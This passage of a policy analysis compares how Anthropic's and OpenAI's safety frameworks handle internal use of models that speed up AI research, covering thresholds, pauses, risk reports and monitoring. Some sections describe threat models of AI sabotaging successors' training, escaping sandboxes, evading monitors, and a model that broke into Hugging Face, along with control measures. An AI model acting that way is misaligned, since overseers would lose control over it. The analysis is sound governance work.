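METR could review the February report because Anthropic let it. Anthropic had the right to redact the review and a general right to veto its publication, though it used neither. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

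Anthropic's policy now requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model past the AI research threshold and is so heavily redacted that readers can't tell whether they agree with it. Anthropic decides whether the model is past the threshold. Its chief executive, board, oversight trust or Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decides whether the redactions are that extensive. The trust can also ask for a review at any time. Unless it did, Anthropic would not have to get an outside review if it wrongly concluded that a model was below the threshold.

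At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, reviews the results of automated tests and may ask for deeper study. The framework calls for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so the group does not decide on test scores alone. Senior management can accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI promises to bring in outside evaluators if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing and if they are "available and feasible".

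Some judgment is unavoidable because a fixed test score would soon be out of date. But the people who make these decisions would also bear the losses from a halt, and the evidence could reasonably be read either way.

### Whether Anthropic has met its threshold

OpenAI's figures are hard to place on its own scale. Judging by the figure Kahn reported, its agents already do more work than one assistant per researcher would. But they fail more than half of the tasks that would take a person a few hours, and a strong mid-career engineer would be expected to finish most such tasks. Even a doubling like Anthropic's would fall far short of the Critical threshold, which is five times the 2024 pace.

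Anthropic's case is much closer. METR's central estimate is just under a doubling, and its confidence interval extends above two. METR attributes a large share of the acceleration to AI, which easily satisfies the policy's condition on automation, since that condition requires only that AI plausibly played a substantial role. The policy does not require AI to produce the whole doubling by itself, so the lower estimate for AI's effect alone doesn't put the company below the threshold. Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which bears on the last condition.

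The main reason for doubt is the baseline. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the speed-up in 2025. If some of that faster period counts as progress without significant AI help, the baseline rises and the current pace is less than double. The policy limits this effect by requiring a pace that lasted at least three model generations.

People who examined the evidence disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed, partly because they were judging different dates. METR thought the July models might have crossed it but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity after METR's October assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it by then.

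Anthropic's own position changed within weeks, and the changes appeared in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Zinner compared three versions:

- The first, from October 26, warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- The second, from November 2, admitted that this had already occurred in the past. It also warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
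- The third, from November 10, announced that "we have met this threshold based on what we expect from future models". The determination also rested on the company's overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models.

The last version also dropped a sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as past the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

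One day before that filing, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which says that the company does not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also says that the model does not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff. The two documents are compatible because the filing concerns the company's overall progress, while the card concerns one model. OpenAI's thresholds apply to individual models, so they could miss an acceleration that comes from many models and the tools built around them.

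Relying on a forecast let Anthropic avoid waiting for another year of results, but it also made the decision harder to check. The filing doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic redacted from its assessment.

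## Anthropic's policy on internal use

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to finish security and safety work before going further once it reached the AI research threshold. This could have forced it to pause. By November, when Anthropic decided it had met the threshold, it had replaced those rules with a policy that mostly requires it to publish what it is doing.

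### The rules before version 3.0

The 2023 policy covered use by employees as well as customers. Later versions kept that scope but made the rules for employees easier to meet. Version 2.0, from October 2024, still required intensive red-teaming for any system open to the public, but only access controls and monitoring for internal use. Lighter rules for employees make sense for preventing misuse, since a company knows who its employees are and can check what they do. Like the 2023 rules, the new ones did not limit AI research by staff.

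Version 2.0 also introduced an AI research threshold, which Anthropic later split into two levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, set requirements for each:

- AI R&D-4, the level for automating entry-level research, required security that would stop most attackers without state backing from stealing the model's weights. It also required an "affirmative case", a document explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to an acceptable level.
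- AI R&D-5, the level for dramatic acceleration, required, at a minimum, security that would stop thieves working for a state, and Anthropic expected to require an affirmative case as well.

The affirmative case matters more for internal use than security does. In the notes to version 2.2, Anthropic explained that the main danger at AI R&D-4 was usually AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" rather than theft of the weights. Such systems could, for example, tamper with the training of their successors.

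Under Version 2.2, if the safeguards were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could first approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If no such measure was adequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

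These rules could have stopped internal use, but they were vague about AI research. Anthropic tied its promise to withdraw a model to the deployment standard, a set of protections against misuse that AI R&D-4 did not require. For a model that lacked only the affirmative case, Anthropic promised more generally to "restrict model deployment and further scaling". Its deployment standards applied to employees, so the natural reading is that this restriction would have covered internal use too, but the policy didn't specify what staff would have to stop doing.

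Anthropic could also relax the rules because of its competitors. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how this exception broadened. The 2023 policy allowed it only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, the policy allowed it if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also have to make a significant effort to persuade the US government to act.

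Anthropic never applied the AI R&D-4 rules to a model. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that level, and two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its policy, which removed the level.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 divides safeguards into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Protection against state-backed thieves moved to the second list, which also contains the closest replacement for the affirmative case, a "strong argument" that a developer's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

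Anthropic's main reason was that the risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused and the others did not, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic also admitted in its announcement that its thresholds had not produced the clear warnings it had hoped for. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower studies had not shown that it was high. Anthropic found it hard to persuade governments or rivals to act on such evidence.

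Version 3.0 replaced the old promises with regular risk reports, a public roadmap of safety goals, and outside review of some of the reports. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic previously started with demanding future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals did not keep up. It now starts with weaker requirements and strengthens them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Version 3.0 did not remove any safeguards already in place.

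Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, from April, made explicit that the company may pause whenever it sees fit, even if the policy doesn't require it. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews. Version 3.3 changed when Anthropic must publish an analysis of an individual model, and version 3.4, from July, revised the AI research threshold and the scope of risk reports. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, still lists version 3.4 as current, so the November threshold decision has not yet led to new rules.

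### The dispute over dropping the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023. Karnofsky wrote that the policies were supposed to push companies to build safeguards, give regulators tested practices to copy, and create agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. An industry-wide pause would have to come from regulation, which had much less political support than Karnofsky had hoped.

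Karnofsky also argued that a promise works best when its target is ambitious but achievable. The old policy got many teams at Anthropic to cooperate on making its models harder to trick into helping with biological weapons, which he thinks would not otherwise have happened. But Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the model weights from state-backed attackers by then, as the policy would then require, unless Anthropic paused, possibly for years, or slowed down almost as much. He did not think Anthropic should do that on its own.

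A rule that is too demanding to follow can also distort the evidence. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would stop the company's work, the people who decide have a reason to find that it hasn't. Karnofsky doubted that a policy like this would slow any leading developer much, so he saw little harm in admitting that.

Many readers of the post objected. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance and that they should hold Anthropic to it. The employees had said that the details might change as the company learned more, but not that the promise depended on what rivals did. Another reader argued that the promise to pause was the main point of the policy, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Others argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if its leaders can rewrite the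 rule when they no longer want to pause.

Karnofsky accepted that the policy had been easy to read as a firm promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. But he noted that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might do so if competitors did not adopt similar rules. He was also surprised by how few specific examples people gave of promises and who had made them. The reader who reported the conversations agreed that Karnofsky's own statements had been consistent, but was complaining about what other employees had said.

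Outsiders can't check those conversations, but the published policy supports the readers' interpretation. The first page of version 2.2 describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and Anthropic put the exception for competitors in a footnote, so a reader could reasonably have taken the commitment literally.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but came to view it more positively. They would rather have a company admit its limits than maintain a promise it would not honor. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and the exception for competitors had made the promise conditional. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a clear promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They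 also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

They mainly criticize the new system for letting Anthropic set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact. They suggest some promises that Anthropic could still make alone and that would burden it little, such as requiring the board's approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability level. If that rule had covered internal deployment, the board would at least have had to make a decision before internal use began.

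Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met in November, less than nine months after it removed most of the drawbacks of doing so. This gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. But the declaration appeared in a prospectus, where a company has strong legal reasons to warn investors, so Anthropic might have made it under the old policy too.

The November example also shows how much Anthropic gave up. The closest equivalent in version 2.2 was AI R&D-5, which required protection against theft by state-backed attackers. If Anthropic had kept that version and decided that a model had reached that level, it would have had to finish putting this protection in place, pause, use the exception for competitors, or rewrite the policy under much closer public scrutiny.

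### What Anthropic must publish about internal models

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report must cover every public model, but it must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than the models in an earlier report. Any model that Anthropic uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" automatically meets this test.

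Anthropic's current policy describes these models as "internally deployed", so "deployment" in that text can include use by the company's own staff. The Seoul commitments left open whether the term covers such use.

If Anthropic determines that an internal model significantly exceeds the misalignment or automation risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, even if its next report is due later. Each model is compared with those whose risks are already public, so Anthropic could not avoid the rule indefinitely by making each internal model only slightly riskier than the one before.

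The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model is significantly riskier, and the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. If staff start using a new model on January 10, 2027, and Anthropic makes the determination on February 20, the analysis is due by March 22, ten weeks after staff started using the model. If today's rule had applied to Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had made the determination on the first day of internal use, the analysis would have been due on March 26, 2026. The public would have learned about the model 12 days before Anthropic announced it, but staff would already have used it for a month.

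The rule also covers fewer dangers for internal models than for public ones. Chemical or biological weapons risks can require a separate analysis for a public release, but only misalignment and automated research can do so for an internal model. If staff had a model much better at designing pathogens but no riskier in those two ways, Anthropic would not have to disclose it within 30 days.

When Anthropic deploys a riskier model internally between reports, it must also explain later how it made the decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable. This review could reveal a mistake, but only after staff have been using the model.

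The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report and decide whether the company's plans for development and deployment should change. They then inform the board and the trust. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the trust must also approve the report. The officer also approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, which may include giving staff access to a model. But Anthropic doesn't specify how safe a model must be before the officer can approve such a decision.

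In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic describes how it reviews models before deploying them internally, automatically monitors what they do, reviews the code they submit, and uses restricted environments to limit what they can reach. It argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use.

The scaling policy doesn't require the review before internal deployment. But once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a risk report, it has to keep the safeguard or report the change, usually in a later risk report. So it could shorten or drop the review without breaking the policy, as long as it disclosed the change. Anthropic also promises to try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

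Employees have some ability to check this. Anthropic must give the unredacted report to at least 200 of them, although before July it promised the report to all staff with regular clearance. Employees can also report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside organisation checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether it was right to use a model.

### What crossing the AI research threshold requires

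At the threshold, Anthropic plans to do five things:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers in the world
- reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development and uses AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models
- examine Claude's behaviour systematically, including by studying the model's internal workings
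- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to find them
- publish its progress and findings in risk reports, subject to outside review

The logs are the most relevant to internal use. According to Zinner, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes on more of its development work. Good logs would help people see what the models had done and might reveal sabotage, but they would not slow the research.

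The bug bounty goal has little to do with internal use, because it concerns outsiders who want help with weapons. Anthropic had already met that goal by the time it reached the threshold. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic finished on October 6, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties it ran between April and September. It had launched the security projects by April. Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments. It can change them, though it promises to try not to lower a goal just because it has missed it.

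The recommendations for the industry would restrict internal use much more. Anthropic thinks a developer at the threshold should be able to make a strong case that even employees with the most access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require rules on internal use that even the chief executive could not bypass. The developer should also show that its models do not have dangerous goals, and allow for the possibility that AI systems manipulated the evidence. A company that made these standards conditions for internal use would have to stop that use if it could not meet them. But Anthropic presents them as recommendations, and promises only to say in its risk reports whether it thinks it meets them.

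Anthropic recommends a similar argument at an earlier point, when AI systems have enough access and ability that they could plausibly sabotage a company's work. It expects to keep meeting this standard but makes no guarantee. At this stage, Anthropic itself plans to report on its models, its monitoring and the overall risk.

It is unclear whether the November decision triggered all the duties linked to the threshold. Outside review is guaranteed only when a particular model has passed the threshold, but the decision was based on future models. Anthropic could therefore have met the threshold without having a model that requires the review. Zinner reports that the company is still "evaluating the implications" and has promised further reports.

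### When the policy still requires a delay

An appendix to version 3.4 contains the only promises to delay. They depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a model past the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
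| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To reduce risk at least as much as those competitors do | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

In the first two situations, Anthropic would delay "AI development and deployment as needed". Deployment in this policy can include use by staff, so a delay could mean stopping internal use. The words "as needed" let Anthropic decide which activities to delay.

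The table leaves out the situation that worried Anthropic when it rewrote the policy, in which a less careful rival is close behind. Suppose Anthropic and two competitors are all about to pass the threshold, and only one of the competitors can show that its risks are contained. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because the other competitor can't show that its risks are contained. Anthropic would not have to delay even if its own safeguards were worse than the careful competitor's.

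Both promises also require evidence about models that competitors may be using only internally. Companies publish little about such models, so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that no rival is close, or strong evidence that all of them are safe. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgment. The promises therefore become less likely to apply as developers hide more about their internal models.

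Anthropic can still choose to slow down, and it has done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. The essay announced voluntary steps that Amodei hopes to formalise over time. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that one of these steps is a pause in the general release of new advanced models. That pause does not by itself affect internal use. Like the release pause, the delayed training run and the 14-day wait are not part of the scaling policy.

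According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges in its October roadmap that policies against deploying dangerous models may need to be combined with measures on the pace of research. The company plans to publish a framework for this by mid-January 2027.

For now, the policy does not require Anthropic to stop using a model internally just because the model is too capable. The appendix could require Anthropic to stop only if its competitors were all far behind or all demonstrably safe, and Anthropic would decide whether either was true. In every other case, its researchers may keep using the model while the company prepares its report.

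## OpenAI's policy on internal use

OpenAI still has the kind of pause rule that Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Its Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025) requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework mentions internal use in several places, but most of its requirements concern release or training. At the High threshold, the requirements are less demanding for a model that speeds up AI research than for one that helps with weapons or hacking.

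### Which internal models the framework covers

The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless OpenAI has already dealt with the risks in an earlier safeguards report. Its examples include any AI agent that substantially advances the frontier, "including significant agents deployed only internally". Deployment can therefore mean use by staff, as in Anthropic's policy.

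OpenAI promises to run automated tests on every covered model before deploying it. For a much stronger internal agent, the tests should come before staff start using it. But OpenAI doesn't specify how many people can try an agent before its use counts as deployment, so a small team could perhaps start earlier. If OpenAI forecasts that a model might pose a severe risk before release, it also promises to choose a checkpoint during development and apply the framework to it. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

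The public may not hear about any of this. OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", but doesn't say whether an internal deployment can be a major one. It also sets no deadline for publishing, such as the 30 days in Anthropic's policy.

### What OpenAI requires at the High threshold

Generally, a model with High capability must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework also lists specific duties for each area of capability.

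| Area | Required whether or not OpenAI releases the model | Also required for release | Also required for large-scale internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Nothing listed |
| Cybersecurity | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | Nothing listed | Nothing listed |

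AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the text, also lists security controls as the only consequence of a model reaching High in self-improvement. These controls are meant to prevent theft of the model or tampering with it. They restrict access to employees whose jobs require it, require multi-factor authentication, and record who used what. Once researchers have access, the controls don't limit how much AI research they do with the model.

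Once a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement, OpenAI's policy is mainly to prepare for the next threshold, Critical. It wants to make significant progress on safety research, operations and security before a model gets there. This approach depends on a long gap between the two thresholds, which a High model shortens by speeding up the research that leads to Critical.

The framework may also require a "misalignment" safeguards report, which would have to explain how OpenAI protects against a model that pursues harmful goals of its own. OpenAI names this report as a potential response for a model at High in any area, in a separate list of risks that it is still studying. Its list of duties for self-improvement doesn't mention the report, so it is unclear whether the report is mandatory in that area.

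### Large-scale internal deployment

The phrase "large-scale internal deployment" appears only in the cybersecurity duties, and OpenAI never defines it. Scale could mean the number of employees, the number of agents running at once, or the computing power they use. Ten researchers who each run 500 agents would be a small deployment by the first measure but a large one by the second. The British government's 2023 paper gave internal use as an example of small-scale deployment.

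OpenAI's researchers rely so heavily on its established agents that this use is surely large-scale by now. It is harder to say when use of a new model becomes large-scale. If a few teams get it first and others join over several weeks, OpenAI can decide for itself when the safeguards become mandatory.

The framework explains that cybersecurity gets this extra duty because a model that could break out of a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running code) or get around monitoring could undermine OpenAI's ability to track every other risk. The same concern applies to a model that writes much of the company's research code, since it works inside the same systems. The cybersecurity duties may cover most such models anyway, because a model good enough to act as a research engineer will probably also be good at finding security flaws.

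Appendix C.2 of the framework describes safeguards against a misaligned model. OpenAI has to consider every plausible known way in which the model could cause severe harm, and show that at least one of five arguments deals with it:

- The model can't carry out the harm on its own.
- It applies human values consistently in new situations and shows very little sign of deception.
- It follows instructions reliably, and those instructions rule out the harm.
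- People and AI monitors would catch the model and stop it.
- The model lacks the access or permissions it would need.

The first argument is hard to make about agents that already complete research tasks without help, so OpenAI would have to rely mostly on the model's behaviour, monitoring and limits to its access. In the appendix, OpenAI suggests having a second AI watch the agent, requiring human approval for some actions, keeping logs that nobody can edit, and restricting internet access. To check the monitors, testers could train an agent to be hostile and see whether the monitors detect what it does. OpenAI calls all of these measures illustrative, so it could choose others.

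All five arguments concern harm that the model itself would carry out. A well-behaved model could satisfy them all and still help OpenAI build a far stronger successor in two months. The framework's most specific safeguards for internal use would therefore make sabotage less likely without limiting how much a model could speed up research.

### What the halt at Critical covers

At the Critical level in any of the three areas of capability, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard".

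Specifying safeguards is much quicker than building them. Suppose a model reaches Critical on March 1, and OpenAI finishes specifying the safeguards on March 20 but needs until June 30 to put them in place. Under the halt clause alone, development could resume on March 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes halt commitments more strictly, as promises to stop if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company can put suitable protections in place.

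Another part of OpenAI's framework narrows this gap by requiring a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whatever the company's release plans. A written standard doesn't reduce risk by itself, so the natural reading is that development should wait until June 30. But the framework's only explicit requirement to halt ends once OpenAI has specified the standard, and the framework doesn't specify what OpenAI must do if the safeguards are still only half built.

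OpenAI could also avoid the halt by writing the standard in advance. It had not done so in April 2025, when its detailed examples covered only High. It has good reason to start early on self-improvement, because it is trying to build the kind of system that the threshold describes. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, includes an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals. If the standard were ready before that system reached Critical, the condition for ending the halt would already be met, leaving only the duty to have safeguards during development.

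The term "further development" is also ambiguous. It could mean only more training of the model that reached Critical, in which case OpenAI's researchers could keep using that model to write code and generate data for its successor. Or it could mean all development of frontier models, including the successor.

The broad reading fits self-improvement better. OpenAI warns that at this threshold, new capabilities and risks could emerge too quickly for its current oversight to handle. Most of those capabilities would appear in later models, so stopping work on only the first model would do little to reduce the danger. The framework also requires safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, which could include the successor. A company under pressure to continue could still defend the narrow reading, because the framework sets thresholds for individual models.

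The strongest wording on internal use is in a heading, "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development". This suggests that staff shouldn't use a Critical model until the safeguards are ready. But the text below the heading requires safeguards "during development" and doesn't mention internal use.

### How a rival's model can change the requirements

The exception for rivals lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections. The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, and OpenAI must share information showing that it is still more protective than the rival.

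OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, describes the exception as applying when a rival "releases" a high-risk system, but the framework says "develop or release". A model that a rival uses only internally could therefore also trigger the exception, although OpenAI would find it hard to confirm the model's capabilities and safeguards.

The exception applies to the level of safeguards and doesn't mention the halt. It could still shorten a halt, because OpenAI would need less time to specify a weaker standard.

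The condition about overall risk should make the exception hard to use for AI research, because each company that uses AI to build much stronger AI without good oversight adds a risk of its own, even if a rival is doing the same. By contrast, if terrorists can already get help from a rival's model, a second model with similar weaknesses may add little danger.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without a formal change to the requirements. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce how much that risk influenced a decision.

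### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would "evolve" its safety framework. An unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests suggested that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI wanted a framework that combined monitoring, alignment and security across training and deployment. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company had concluded that its old framework no longer suited the systems it was building.

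OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewrite as of early December. *Path to Astra*, the September 1 post that designated Astra OpenAI's first Critical model, still linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI therefore seems to have missed its target of updating the framework before any model reached this level. The company has not made clear whether the new version will treat internal use separately or change the AI research threshold.

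OpenAI changed its monitoring right away. Before August, it mainly monitored internal deployments of frontier models and large reinforcement learning runs, and didn't monitor every case in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, another of its models. Since August 7, it has also required monitoring whenever anyone runs Astra with tools, including for everyday internal work.

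The system examines a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to confirm it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

This rule does require stopping internal use, but only the suspicious activity, not every use of the model. Because it covers dangerous behaviour, a model that sped up research without doing anything suspicious would never trigger it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it watches. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates the share, because the estimate doesn't cover all of the company's computing. These August rules describe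 OpenAI's current practice, and the company hasn't promised to keep them unchanged.

### Safety cases for training

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further on training, arguing that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the activity is safe enough to go ahead, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new AI abilities are hard to predict.

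The guidelines include several ways to stop a run. According to a Chinese-language account by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond to it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the affected training pauses automatically. OpenAI should also have a plan to pause all relevant runs if someone discovers a flaw that undermines the safety case.

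Giving the safety chief a veto would be a significant change, because the safety chief could then stop a training run even if every other reviewer wanted it to continue. Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, can accept any remaining risk, and can act without the Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse these decisions.

But the vetoes and automatic pauses apply to training, so researchers could still use the latest checkpoint from a stopped run unless a separate rule prevented it.

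Two of the guidelines do affect internal use. One requires tamper-proof records of what agents do in internal deployment as well as in training. *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that the other recommends that companies be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's answers. If OpenAI discovered in June that a model it had used since March was misaligned, it could find out what the model had contributed to its successor and try to remove those contributions. This would help repair the damage, but only after the model had been used for three months.

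OpenAI presented the guidelines as recommendations it was already putting into practice and expected to revise. It was still working on the framework that would codify them, so they were not yet firm commitments.

### What OpenAI describes as current practice

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, is the company's fullest public account of its safeguards. It divides them into three stages, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment. For internal deployment, it describes testing a model's alignment and closely monitoring its behaviour. The external stage adds protection against misuse by customers.

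OpenAI has also become better at stopping its models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese report on the November account, says that training takes place offline and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. For research work, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed an announcement of Control Room, a new way to "track and stop AI workloads".

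Being able to stop a model quickly makes a pause pledge easier to keep, but the company still has to decide to stop it. The November account describes what OpenAI does now, and the Preparedness Framework doesn't require OpenAI to disclose when it drops one of the safeguards in that account. Anthropic does have to disclose when it drops a safeguard it described in a risk report.

In a post on long-running models, OpenAI reports that it paused the internal deployment of a new model in response to several incidents and rebuilt the safety system around it. The company can therefore take a model away from its own staff when it thinks the risk is too high, but the post doesn't attribute the pause to a threshold in the framework.

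OpenAI's latest proposal applies to the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a company post that calls for limits on how far AI systems can exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, so it doesn't yet commit OpenAI to anything.

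### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in the European Union and California. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But the company designates the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its official framework under SB 53, the California law that requires developers to comply with what they publish. The halt clause is in the Preparedness Framework but not in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so California's duty to comply may not cover the clause.

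The newer framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework's four risk categories are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Self-improvement appears as a possible cause of loss of control, but the levels in that category describe how independent and deceptive a model is, not how much it speeds up research.

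One sentence in OpenAI's policy does link internal use to risk. A model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" if the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that OpenAI should not approve internal use of a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

The matching prohibition is weaker. If the risk is too high, the model "is not deployed" until OpenAI has reduced the risk. The approval sentence lists internal use and deployment separately, which suggests that "deployed" means released to customers. But the document also refers to models deployed internally. OpenAI also decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes material changes and its reasons within 30 days.

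### Whether OpenAI ever has to stop internal use

No clause in OpenAI's policy clearly requires the company to stop using a model internally if the model speeds up AI research too much. Researchers can keep using a model rated High for AI research if the security controls are in place.

OpenAI would have to limit internal use in one clear case. If a model is at High for cybersecurity and lacks safeguards against misalignment, the company must not deploy it internally on a large scale, though it decides what "large" means. Under a strict reading of the Preparedness Framework, staff also could not use a model at Critical to build its successor until the safeguards were working. Under the narrow reading, OpenAI would stop training the model, but its researchers could keep using it.

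## Internal use in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and other developers

Google DeepMind limits internal use for AI research itself, whereas OpenAI's clearest limit on internal use applies to models that are good at hacking. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), once a model crosses one of the company's AI research thresholds, staff need an approved safety case before using it to automate AI research. Meta and xAI also cover internal use in their newest frameworks, but in vaguer terms. Three leading Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, have published no framework.

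### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists version 3.1, from April 17, 2026, as the latest. This version keeps the two AI research thresholds from September 2025, one for speeding up AI progress and one for automating the work of a whole research team. It also has a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when it understands its surroundings and evades basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control.

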